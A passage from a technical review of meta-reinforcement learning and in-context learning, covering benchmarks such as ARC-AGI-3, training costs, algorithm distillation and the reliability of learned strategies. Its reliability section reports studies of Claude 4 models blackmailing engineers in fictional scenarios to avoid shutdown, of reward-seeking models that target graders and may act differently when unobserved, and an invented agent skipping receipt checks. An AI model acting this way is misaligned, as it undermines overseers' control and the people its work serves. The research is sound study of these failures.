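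Yang and colleagues also report that MAGE adapts to opponents it did not face in training. Against a stronger version of the tic-tac-toe program, its draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over a trial. Under the study's main measure, a trial is solved once any episode has succeeded. If the draw rate is calculated the same way, independent retries without any adaptation would raise it to 99% by the third episode.

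Every opponent also stays the same throughout a trial. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) points out that old entries in a transcript can mislead an agent if the environment changes partway through. Success on held-out tasks doesn't show whether an agent would detect such a change and stop relying on its earlier experience.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) replaced repeated attempts at one task with a sequence of ten different tasks that share a hidden rule. In one game, the model has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for this, often began later rounds by halving the range as usual, even though the same answers kept recurring. Sometimes a model identified the pattern but didn't use it.

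Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its total reward over all ten tasks. They compared it with a copy trained on one task at a time and with the original model. In familiar games with hidden rules that were not in training, its total reward was on average 26% higher than the copy's and 55% higher than the original model's. On games held out entirely, its lead over the original model shrank to 14%, and they did not compare it with the single-task copy there. When number guessing was the held-out game, the trained model's reward fell by 9% from the first task to the last. Part of the 14% may therefore come from playing each game better, rather than from learning more from one game to the next.

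The researchers also tested exploration separately from the use of what it finds. They let one agent play the first few tasks, then gave its transcript to another agent, which played the rest. In number guessing, reward on the later tasks was 13% to 30% higher when the sequence-trained agent played them than when the agent trained on single tasks did. Using the sequence-trained agent for the earlier tasks instead raised that reward by only 1% to 17%. The main gain came from using information better, the skill that has to pass a threshold before exploration is worthwhile.

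*VLRLA* (2026) extends reward-based in-context learning to a robot. The robot is told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there are two plates, and only one earns a reward. Over 44 runs, success rose steadily after the first episode, once the robot had a reward to learn from. This is a very simple case, because with two plates a single result shows which one is correct. The training data came from relabelled expert demonstrations.

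### What pretraining contributes

ORBIT's test games, which Lin and colleagues describe as "completely unseen", were new to the model in the reinforcement learning phase, but mazes and Mastermind, and explanations of how to solve them, are common in the kind of text that language models learn from. The prompts also include the rules of Mastermind, a statement that the task stays the same from one episode to the next, and an instruction to use what the model found earlier. An RL² agent has to discover all this from its rewards. Mastermind also resembles Wordle, one of the training games, in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns which letters are right and which are in the wrong place.

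ORBIT's results therefore show transfer beyond the games used in reinforcement learning, but not that the model can learn a game unlike anything in its pretraining text. The original model had the same pretraining and solved only 27% of the Mastermind codes in its third episode, so pretraining alone wasn't enough. Meta-training seems to have taught the model to apply its existing knowledge to the contents of its transcript. That would also explain why a few thousand trials were enough.

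Researchers can limit how much pretraining helps by randomising part of the task. Chen and colleagues did this with Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They replaced the four direction keys with the letters A to D and assigned the directions at random in each environment, so the model cannot have learned from pretraining text which letter means "left" in the current one. After each episode, the model writes a short hint for itself, which it sees at the start of the next episode, where the task is new but the controls are the same.

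| Success rate of Qwen3-8B | First task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 28% |
| After training | 45% | 76% |

Training widened the gap between the first and fourth tasks from 10 to 31 percentage points. The first-task score can't rise much further, because on some maps a wrong guess can fail immediately. For example, an agent that starts with holes on three sides has a 75% chance of falling into one on its first move. Pretraining still helps with reading the map, planning a route and everything else except the controls.

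This model also improved in two domains outside its training: a game of combining elements with random recipes, and a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal, however, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones when the tasks differed, so the improvement there isn't evidence of learning from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues think it did no better because those tasks had little in common.

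Chen and colleagues also criticise the earlier methods LaMer, MAGE and ORBIT for repeating the same task, which they consider closer to giving a model more tries at a problem than to classic meta-reinforcement learning. They object to ORBIT giving a whole trial one score, because this doesn't show which episode deserved the credit. In their early experiments, this approach failed to train the model on the scrambled controls. They instead score each episode by the average reward from that point on, and compare it only with episodes at the same position in other trials.

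### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A more thorough way to limit the help from pretraining is to invent new games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) did this in *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of small puzzle games on a 64×64 grid of coloured squares. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To test for novelty, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

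The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers run, and 55 reserved for a competition. Its score rewards players who need few actions. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, an agent that completes the first k of L levels in a game scores

$$\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\;\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,e_l\right)$$

Here e_l, the agent's efficiency on level l, is the ratio of the human baseline to the agent's number of actions, squared and then capped at 1.15. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that finishes all six levels of a game with twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 25%. One that finishes only the first level scores 4.8% if it matches the baseline and 0.5% if it takes three times as many actions. An agent that scores below 1% may therefore still have completed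 a few levels slowly.

In March 2026, people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. An inability to learn new rules explains only part of these low scores. Alongside its own benchmark of text games, *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five extra games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The imitation wasn't exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relationships. But people also lost the efficiency advantage they had on the original games, which suggests that much of the difficulty for AI systems was in reading the grids.

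Memory was another obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarising older context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up leaves out provider-specific settings to compare models fairly.

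ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's September 2026 scores as 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one, both records at the time.

The gap between the standard and adapted set-ups shows how much in-context learning depends on what the system keeps. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. At the maximum setting in the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar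 games of this kind at least as efficiently as people do.

This ability could come from meta-reinforcement learning over many games, from general training in reasoning, or from practice on large numbers of games similar to the public ones, and the scores don't show which. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this last kind of practice, intended or not, affected its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned that code. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful solutions, and repeat this until the training tasks cover nearly everything a test might contain, which leaves the model little to adapt to.

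The unreleased ARC-AGI-3 games make this harder, but a model that completes a new game in few actions may have learned it quickly or may have recognised its mechanics from thousands of similar games. Comparing copies of the same model with and without a particular kind of training, as Jiang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did with small models, would help to distinguish these explanations.

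## What meta-training costs and how to reduce it

GPT-6 Astra learned new games in few actions and AdA learned new tasks in few attempts, but only after a very large amount of training. Whether such training is worthwhile depends largely on how many new tasks the agent will face. Beck and colleagues expect meta-reinforcement learning to be most useful where agents often have to adapt, or where an inexperienced learner could do damage.

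### The break-even point

Suppose meta-training takes C environment steps. Learning one task from scratch takes S_scratch steps, and the meta-trained agent learns it in S_adapt steps. Meta-training saves steps overall if the number of new tasks N satisfies

$$N>\frac{C}{S_{\text{scratch}}-S_{\text{adapt}}}$$

AdA's meta-training took 100 billion steps, after which thirteen attempts at a new task take at most 3,900 steps. If we assume that learning one XLand task from scratch takes 10 million steps, AdA would start to save steps overall after about 10,000 tasks, or about 100,000 tasks if learning each one takes only 1 million steps. Including the 25 billion steps that trained AdA's teacher raises both task counts by a quarter.

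Halving the 3,900 steps AdA takes on a new task would bring the break-even point forward by only two tasks, so the way to save steps overall is to use fewer of them in meta-training.

But simulated steps can run much faster than real ones, so the total number of steps is not always what matters. AdA takes 7.5 steps per second of game time, so its meta-training amounts to more than 400 years of play, which DeepMind's computers simulated in four weeks. A physical robot acting at the same rate would need 15 days of non-stop practice to take 10 million steps, and less than nine minutes to take 3,900. Beck and colleagues report that most researchers who apply meta-reinforcement learning to robots meta-train in simulation. If a real step took as many resources as 1,000 simulated ones, the break-even point in the example would fall from 10,000 tasks to ten, provided that the skills learned in simulation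 worked on the real robot.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula counts all steps equally, but larger networks need more computation per step. AdA and its teacher trained on 64 Google TPUv3 devices for about five weeks, and AdA had still not converged. Larger versions of AdA learned more from each step, but *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* warns that the largest may not be the best choice when computation is taken into account.

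Published step counts usually cover only the final run. If each of the 100 configurations that Wang and colleagues tried for their main bandit result used the same 2 million pulls, the search took 200 million pulls. Unreliable training also adds runs. One in five of Norman and Clune's RL² bandit runs succeeded, and at that rate researchers would need five runs on average to get one useful agent.

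People also have to build the tasks. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-reinforcement learning moves human effort from designing learning algorithms to designing training environments.

For language models, the largest omission is pretraining. It serves many other purposes, so there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count as meta-training. But users constantly give a widely used model new tasks, which makes the break-even point easier to reach. Nottingham (2025) argues in *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?* that meta-learning could make up for the inefficiency of reinforcement learning on language models. The post cites an estimate that a yes-or-no reward at the end of a long attempt provides about 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 3 to 16 bits per token in pretraining. It offers no experimental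 evidence that meta-learning would close this gap.

### Published costs

The table lists training costs for systems from earlier sections. The last column gives the main reason each row is hard to compare with the others.

| System | Meta-training | Training tasks | Experience on a new task | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' network, two-armed bandits | 2 million pulls | 20,000 | 100 pulls | Leaves out the search over 100 configurations |
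| PEARL, point robot | About 1 million steps | Not given here | About 5 episodes | Extra guiding reward during meta-training |
| METTA, maze | 1.5 million steps | 100 | 195 steps on average | Counts steps to the goal or the time limit |
| Agents on Meta-World's ML45 | Varies by study | 4,500 in 45 families | 3 to 25 episodes | Adaptation budgets differ between studies |
| AdA | 100 billion steps, plus 25 billion for its teacher | Pool of 25 billion | Up to 3,900 steps | Practised at most about 5% of the pool |
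| LPG | About 10 billion steps | 15 types of environment | 1–30 million steps | New agents start with random weights |
| Disco57 | About 34 billion steps | 57 games | 20–200 million steps | New agents start with random weights |
| ORBIT | 19,200 or 76,800 episodes | 2,560 versions of five games | 3 episodes | Leaves out pretraining |

The figure of 4,500 training goals for ML45 comes from Grigsby and colleagues, who used 100 goals in each of the 45 training families. It overstates the benchmark's variety. Even with all 4,500 goals, the method they used to infer an objective from reward-labelled examples failed on the five held-out families.

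The break-even formula is of little use for LPG and Disco57, because a hand-designed algorithm also trains each agent from scratch, often for a similar number of steps. The benefit of a learned update rule may therefore be higher final rewards rather than shorter training.

### Imitating recorded learning histories

RL² has to discover a learning strategy by trial and error. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, copied an existing one instead. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last successful ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

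$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here a is the recorded action at step t of task n, h is the history up to that point, and o is the current observation. The recorded behaviour improves over time, so the transformer can predict it accurately only by learning how experience leads to better actions. On a new task, the transformer acts, adds the results to its context and improves without updating its weights.

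The recordings have to include the agents' learning. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer only on the behaviour of agents that had already mastered their tasks, and it mostly failed on new tasks because its training data had no examples of an agent searching. The context also has to be long enough to show improvement. In one grid world, the transformer trained on recordings of learning needed two to four episodes of context to learn a near-optimal strategy.

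The tests used grid worlds and a 3D water maze, all with invisible goals. Algorithm Distillation trained on 2,000 recorded histories for each grid world and 4,000 for the water maze. It matched RL² on the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in the water maze. RL² trained for 1 billion steps, but only to estimate the best achievable performance, so this comparison does not measure how many training steps imitation saves.

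Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the original algorithm, and it learned new tasks much faster than that algorithm did. They compared the two in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9×9 grid, which allows 6,561 tasks. They ran the original algorithm on 2,048 of these tasks for 2,000 episodes each, but trained the transformer on only every tenth episode.

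Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a formula that helps to explain how an imitator can be faster. If x is the history in the transformer's context, the best imitator chooses action a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P_{\text{source}}(a\mid x,M)$$

The imitating transformer weights each possible task M by its probability and averages what the source algorithm would do in each. If x contained the source's complete history, this would mean copying the source, because the source has no other information about the task. But when nine in ten episodes are missing, the transformer has to predict the actions of a learner with ten times as much experience as the context shows, which it can do only by inferring the task from less evidence.

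The objective rewards accurate imitation rather than high return, so a poor source algorithm limits performance. Ma and colleagues found this in their own version of Dark Key-to-Door. Two other methods did better there, but one also needed the optimal actions and the other the desired returns.

Recording the histories can take a lot of training. At 50 steps per episode, the 2,048 runs took about 205 million steps. Each history requires a full training run, so an agent trained on fresh recordings can't break even until it has faced more new tasks than it had training tasks. If it needed 300 episodes per new task instead of 2,000, it would break even after about 2,400 tasks, over half of the roughly 4,500 left in Dark Key-to-Door. The method is far more attractive if the recordings already exist.

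Reducing the number of histories is difficult because the transformer also needs a variety of tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no learning on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat with experience, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

Later methods try to learn more from less data. According to Moeini and colleagues, one replaces the original learning runs with artificial histories of improvement, made by adding gradually fading random noise to an existing policy, even an imperfect one. Another adds network components that detect repeated patterns in the context, and a third gives more weight to actions that led to high rewards. Researchers have also created extra tasks by randomly transforming the observations and actions of existing ones. Run and Ding warn that histories from noisy policies can be ambiguous training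 examples, even though they may be closer to what an agent encounters in use.

*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that skipping too many episodes makes learning on new tasks unstable, while skipping too few greatly increases computation and can slow learning on new tasks.

A transformer's attention needs about four times as much computation when its context doubles. Ma and colleagues reduced this computation with RAD, a system that keeps recent steps in full and repeatedly compresses older ones into a memory of fixed size. They tested it on bandits with an interruption of 50 useless steps halfway through. A standard transformer with the same short context lost what it had learned before the interruption and had to explore again, but RAD did not. RAD also handled interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, which were not in its training, whereas a transformer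 with a much longer context got considerably worse. RAD saves memory and computation, but it still trains on the same recorded histories.

### Training on fixed datasets

Algorithm Distillation is an offline meta-reinforcement learning method, meaning it trains only on stored data. Other offline methods can use recordings that don't show an agent learning. They train a network to infer the task from recorded experience and a policy to act on that inference, much as PEARL does. If the recordings already exist, meta-training takes no new environment steps.

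The main weakness of meta-training on a fixed dataset is that the agent learns to identify tasks from other agents' behaviour but has to identify new ones from its own. Suppose every recording of one maze comes from an agent that turns left and every recording of another from an agent that turns right. The network may learn to tell the mazes apart by the turns rather than by the rewards, and then fail once the agent chooses its own turns. PEARL reduces this problem by giving its encoder only recently collected experience, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

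He, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization in Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Cross-task Contexts*, attribute the problem to overfitting, made worse because existing methods treat each task in isolation. Their method groups the descriptions of training tasks so that similar tasks share information, then trains the network to distinguish similar tasks within that structure. They report better results than existing methods on new tasks. Offline training needs no new environment steps, but the low scores of Nakhaei and colleagues on Meta-World's held-out families show that it can still produce an agent that rarely succeeds.

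### Choosing informative tasks

Agents can also waste experience on tasks that teach them little. AdA's developers compared two ways of choosing tasks with random selection. The first, used in AdA's final training, chooses tasks based on the agent's prediction errors. The second tests each task for ten episodes and rejects it if, for example, the agent already does well or an agent that does nothing would score about the same. With either method, the agent needed far fewer steps and less computation to reach a given score than with random selection.

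Zhan, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, choose a small representative set of tasks, called a coreset, before running MAML. They estimate the direction in which each task would change the initial weights, by making small random changes to the weights and comparing the rewards. They then add tasks to the coreset one at a time, so as to reduce

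$$\sum_{j\in\text{pool}}\;\min_{i\in\text{coreset}}\|g_j-g_i\|$$

Here g_j is the estimated gradient for task j. The sum is small when every task in the pool has a similar task in the coreset. Each chosen task gets a weight equal to the number of tasks it represents.

Let M be the number of tasks in the pool, L the number in the coreset and N the number of training iterations. Without selection, MAML estimates gradients for M tasks in each iteration. With selection, it does so for all M tasks once and then for only L tasks per iteration, so the number of samples falls by a factor of roughly

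$$\frac{MN}{LN+M}$$

With M = 1,000 tasks, N = 1,000 iterations and a coreset of L = 10, the saving is a factor of about 91. Zhan and colleagues prove a saving of order 1/ε, where ε measures how close training must get to a stationary point (weights that no small change would improve). The proof assumes that M and N both grow in proportion to 1/ε while L stays fixed. If M is also fixed, the saving can never exceed M/L, however accurate the solution has to be.

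The theorem also requires smooth rewards, bounded gradients and a pool with many similar tasks. If the tasks differ too much, training on a small coreset may not converge. A rare task adds only one term to the sum, so the coreset may leave it out unless its gradient is very different from the rest. That could hurt the agent if it later faces a task like AdA's Spacer Tool.

In experiments with a cart-pole and two simulated walking or hopping robots, training was about four times as fast as with ordinary MAML. The hopping robot reached a reward of 120 after about 60 iterations, while MAML reached only about 90 after 200. Each iteration took 11% longer, so the speedup in running time was closer to threefold. The coresets contained 20% or 25% of the pool, and the tasks differed only in properties such as mass and friction. The experiments show that selection can help, but they do not directly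 test the theorem, which predicts fewer samples per iteration. Each iteration used a batch of 10 or 32 tasks, and the speedup came from needing fewer iterations.

A separate test on simple control problems supports the selection method itself. Training on ten selected and weighted tasks converged faster than training on all 40. Using the same ten tasks without weights, or ten random tasks, did no better than using the full set.

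### Fine-tuning as an alternative

The break-even formula compares meta-training with learning from scratch, but researchers can also train an ordinary agent on many tasks and then fine-tune its weights on each new one. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked at least as well as meta-reinforcement learning, was simpler, and needed less computation.

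They compared it with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that also learns starting weights. They tested the agents, which all worked from images, on Coinrun (a platform game with many levels), RLBench (a set of robot-arm tasks) and Atari games.

| Benchmark | Training | New tasks | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | 100 million steps on 100 to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million steps per level | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, RL² did not improve |
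| RLBench | 10 tasks, with 5 demonstrations each | 5 tasks, held out one at a time | With 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile, PEARL did not improve |
| Atari | 1 million steps on up to 10 games | 5 games | 100,000 steps per game | Training from scratch was competitive, PEARL did not improve |

The Coinrun result is the strongest evidence against meta-reinforcement learning, because the methods had equal training budgets and up to 10,000 training levels. With 10,000 levels, RL² earned an average reward of 7.8 on the training levels, slightly more than the ordinary multi-task agent's 7.5, so poor training doesn't explain its failure. Reptile's case is less clear, because it earned only 5.3 on those levels. Training the multi-task agent took 10 hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning it took 10 minutes per new level.

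However, Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can recognise from a single observation, such as whether it is playing Pong or Pac-Man, so it has little reason to learn to explore during meta-training. They suggest that PEARL failed because its training never required it to infer the task from experience. When they fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three new Atari games, it did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents. The study is therefore strong evidence for fine-tuning when the agent needs new skills, but weak evidence about tasks that the agent must explore to identify, such as hidden mazes or bandits.

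Fine-tuning also had far more experience than few-shot methods are meant to need. On Coinrun, each update used 65,536 steps, so 2 million steps allowed about 30 updates. A single update took almost 17 times as many steps as the 3,900 in AdA's thirteen attempts, so fine-tuning with these settings could not have changed the weights at all in a comparison limited to 3,900 steps.

Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of training tasks on RLBench and Atari may have limited the performance of every method. But they also cite earlier studies with similar results. Fine-tuning beat RL² and MAML on new Meta-World families in one study, and did about as well as meta-reinforcement learning on simpler benchmarks in another.

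If ordinary multi-task training is the alternative, the break-even formula changes. With C_multi for the cost of multi-task training and S_tune for the steps needed to fine-tune on one task, meta-training saves steps if

$$N>\frac{C-C_{\text{multi}}}{S_{\text{tune}}-S_{\text{adapt}}}$$

When both kinds of training take the same number of steps, as on Coinrun, the right-hand side is zero. Meta-training then saves steps from the first new task, as long as the meta-trained agent adapts faster and performs well enough afterwards. RL² did not perform well enough after adapting. AdA compared well with an agent trained only on single attempts, but the single-attempt agent was not fine-tuned.

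Researchers still use fine-tuning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes multi-task agents on held-out environments, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) combines fine-tuning with meta-learning. The second paper's method, ULEE, trains an agent to adapt to goals it sets for itself, without external rewards. The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on a fixed set of 2,048 new environments. For the same number of fine-tuning steps, up to 1 billion, it earned higher returns than agents trained from scratch or pretrained with DIAYN, an older method that also learns without rewards, but no method solved 80% of the environments.

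Starting from ULEE's agent also improved later meta-training with ordinary rewards, for budgets of up to 5 billion steps. These budgets exclude ULEE's own pretraining, and neither experiment compares that pretraining with ordinary multi-task training. Still, the experiments suggest that it is not always necessary to choose between meta-training and fine-tuning, since an agent can adapt from memory first and then change its weights if that isn't enough.

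## What the evidence says about the reliability of learned strategies

AdA trained for 100 billion steps before it could adapt to a new task within a few attempts. Such long training does not necessarily mean that the resulting ability breaks easily.

### Training cost and coverage

A large number of training steps is poor evidence that a learned strategy is fragile. An agent's response to a situation depends largely on how often training included similar situations and what was rewarded in them, and the total number of steps doesn't measure either.

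AdA could have practised at most about 44 million tasks in its 100 billion training steps. A situation that arises in one task in a thousand could have come up about 44,000 times, but one that arises in one task in 500 million probably never came up. AdA adapted to most newly generated tasks but failed at Spacer Tool, which needs a kind of tool use that is extremely rare in XLand. Both results came from the same training, so the total number of training steps can't explain the difference.

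A gap in coverage also seems to explain a failure in language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. It considers three explanations: training accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour spread from training on other skills, or safety training did not cover such situations.

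The researchers now favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act by itself. When the researchers added tool definitions to the training chats and varied the instructions, misbehaviour in the scenarios fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests. Further reinforcement learning also improved the models' behaviour, which is evidence against the first two explanations.

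When learning is slow because successes are rare, the number of training samples needed does give some indication of reliability. A strategy may then appear in one training run and not the next, as in the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, so researchers should repeat the training before they rely on the method. This is a reason to doubt the training procedure, but an agent that has learned the strategy may still apply it consistently.

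Training on a wide range of situations is a poor guide to reliability, however, when two strategies earn the same reward in all of them. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin during training would make the two strategies earn different rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the automated grader scoring its outputs will reward and aims for that. If the grader scores correctly, a reward-seeker and a model with the intended aims behave identically, however many situations the designers add.

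This is a serious objection to treating coverage as sufficient, because an agent may behave differently in a situation it has practised a million times if it believes that nobody is grading it. But the objection doesn't show that a strategy's fragility is linked to the number of samples needed to learn it, since a model could also learn to seek reward from few samples.

### Behaviours missing from one checkpoint

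A clean test result applies only to the checkpoint tested (a saved copy of the agent's weights at some point in training), because later training can introduce new problems. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, agents began riding boxes only late in training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a way to estimate how quickly a behaviour will spread. It finds that a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a useful predictor of its behaviour afterwards, but that the prevalence of a behaviour can change dramatically in between. Predictions improve when they also take into account how much reward the behaviour earns compared with the alternatives. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage Ā, its log-weight in the policy rises in each batch by

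$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Because π appears in the formula, a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first, even if it earns much more than the alternatives.

Suppose a behaviour starts at 0.1% of attempts and scores a fixed number of standard deviations, g, above the alternatives. When its share of attempts is π, its advantage over the group's average is g(1 − π), because the behaviour raises that average as it spreads. If the weights of the alternatives stay the same, going from 0.1% to 1% takes 89% of the time needed to reach 50%. Halfway through the time needed to reach 50%, the behaviour still appears in only 0.2% of attempts. A test of 100 attempts would then miss it 82% of the time, although training is already on course to make it common. These percentages are the same for any value of g above zero.

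A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts and is rewarded only for the quality of the action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. The paper uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with success. If no sampled action has the trait, that covariance is zero, and selection cannot make the trait more common.

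The absence of a behaviour from training doesn't show that a model won't learn it, because neural networks generalise across behaviours. For example, the model of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues learned to switch tools on a puzzle rule without ever having tried switching tools on that rule. Absence is also hard to establish. It takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

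### Counting tests by task family

Suppose an agent passes every one of n independent tests. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a learned strategy succeeds on all 30 independent test tasks, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is still about 9.5%, or nearly one failure in ten.

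Tasks from the same family are usually not independent, since an agent that can open one simulated door can probably open the same door in another position. A thousand successes with doors put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for doors, but they count as only one observation of whether the agent can handle a new family. The table gives the bounds when each family counts as one observation.

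| Independent families, all passed | Share of families in which the agent might still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The row for two families applies to ORBIT, whose held-out games were mazes and Mastermind. Even if ORBIT had solved every maze and every code, it might still fail in up to 78% of other game families. Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 each have five held-out families, so a method with a perfect score on either benchmark might still fail in up to 45% of other families.

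Counting each family once is right only if success on one of its tasks guarantees success on the rest. Otherwise, more tasks per family add some information. Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for this. With K families, m tasks in each, and a correlation ρ between results within a family, the tests are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, two families with 500 tasks each are worth about four independent tests. Doubling the number of tasks per family would change this very little, while doubling the number of families would double it.

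Separate benchmarks can overlap in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared the scores of OpenAI models on a large set of alignment evaluations, which test for faults such as deception and cheating. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, but 53 evaluations correlated to that degree would provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones. This is a rough guide, because the correlations describe differences between models and may not apply to the effects of a particular kind of training.

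The limits also hold only if the test families are a random sample of those the agent will meet in use. Researchers rarely choose families that way. AdA's developers wrote its 30 single-player test tasks by hand and used the scores to choose training settings, so the 9.5% limit would not apply to AdA even if it had solved all 30. Meta-World's held-out families all use the same robot arm as the training families, so success on them is weak evidence of success with a different robot.

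### Long interactions with frozen weights

An agent that learns from memory can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen, because its next action depends on everything it has recorded. A test lasting three episodes therefore covers only histories of up to three episodes. This is true whether or not the adaptation counts as a search, which is disputed in the case of Botvinick's networks.

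Extra experience helped the maze world models but harmed the transformer that Ma and colleagues interrupted for longer than in training. A short test isn't enough to tell whether extra experience will help or harm.

In an invented example, an agent processes refunds and keeps notes from one case to the next. In each case it has a 1% chance of trying a shortcut that its designers didn't intend, such as approving the refund without checking the receipt. The shortcut saves time, so the agent notes it and uses it in every later case. In a test of three cases, 97% of copies of the agent never try the shortcut. After 100 cases, 63% have found and adopted it, even though their weights haven't changed.

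More short tests would help to reveal the first use of the shortcut. In 1,000 tests of three cases each, about 30 copies would try it. But a tester who saw this as a 1% error rate would badly underestimate the problem, because a copy that tries the shortcut tends to keep using it, which only a longer test would show.

Designers can test agents for as long as they intend to use them, or clear an agent's memory before its history grows longer than those tested. Clearing the memory returns an RL² agent to its starting state, but discards what the agent has learned about its task.

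### An outer loop that reveals a hidden incentive

An agent can also learn a strategy that works reliably but that its designers didn't want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed that adding an outer loop can produce such a strategy without any change to the reward.

Their simplest reinforcement learning test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximise only the current round's reward and always defect. Cooperation is a sign of the unwanted strategy of giving up reward now to improve the agent's situation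 later.

Without an outer loop, agents trained by a standard policy-gradient algorithm almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents in large populations often cooperated. Agents that happened to cooperate entered the next round in a better position, scored higher, and were more likely to be copied.

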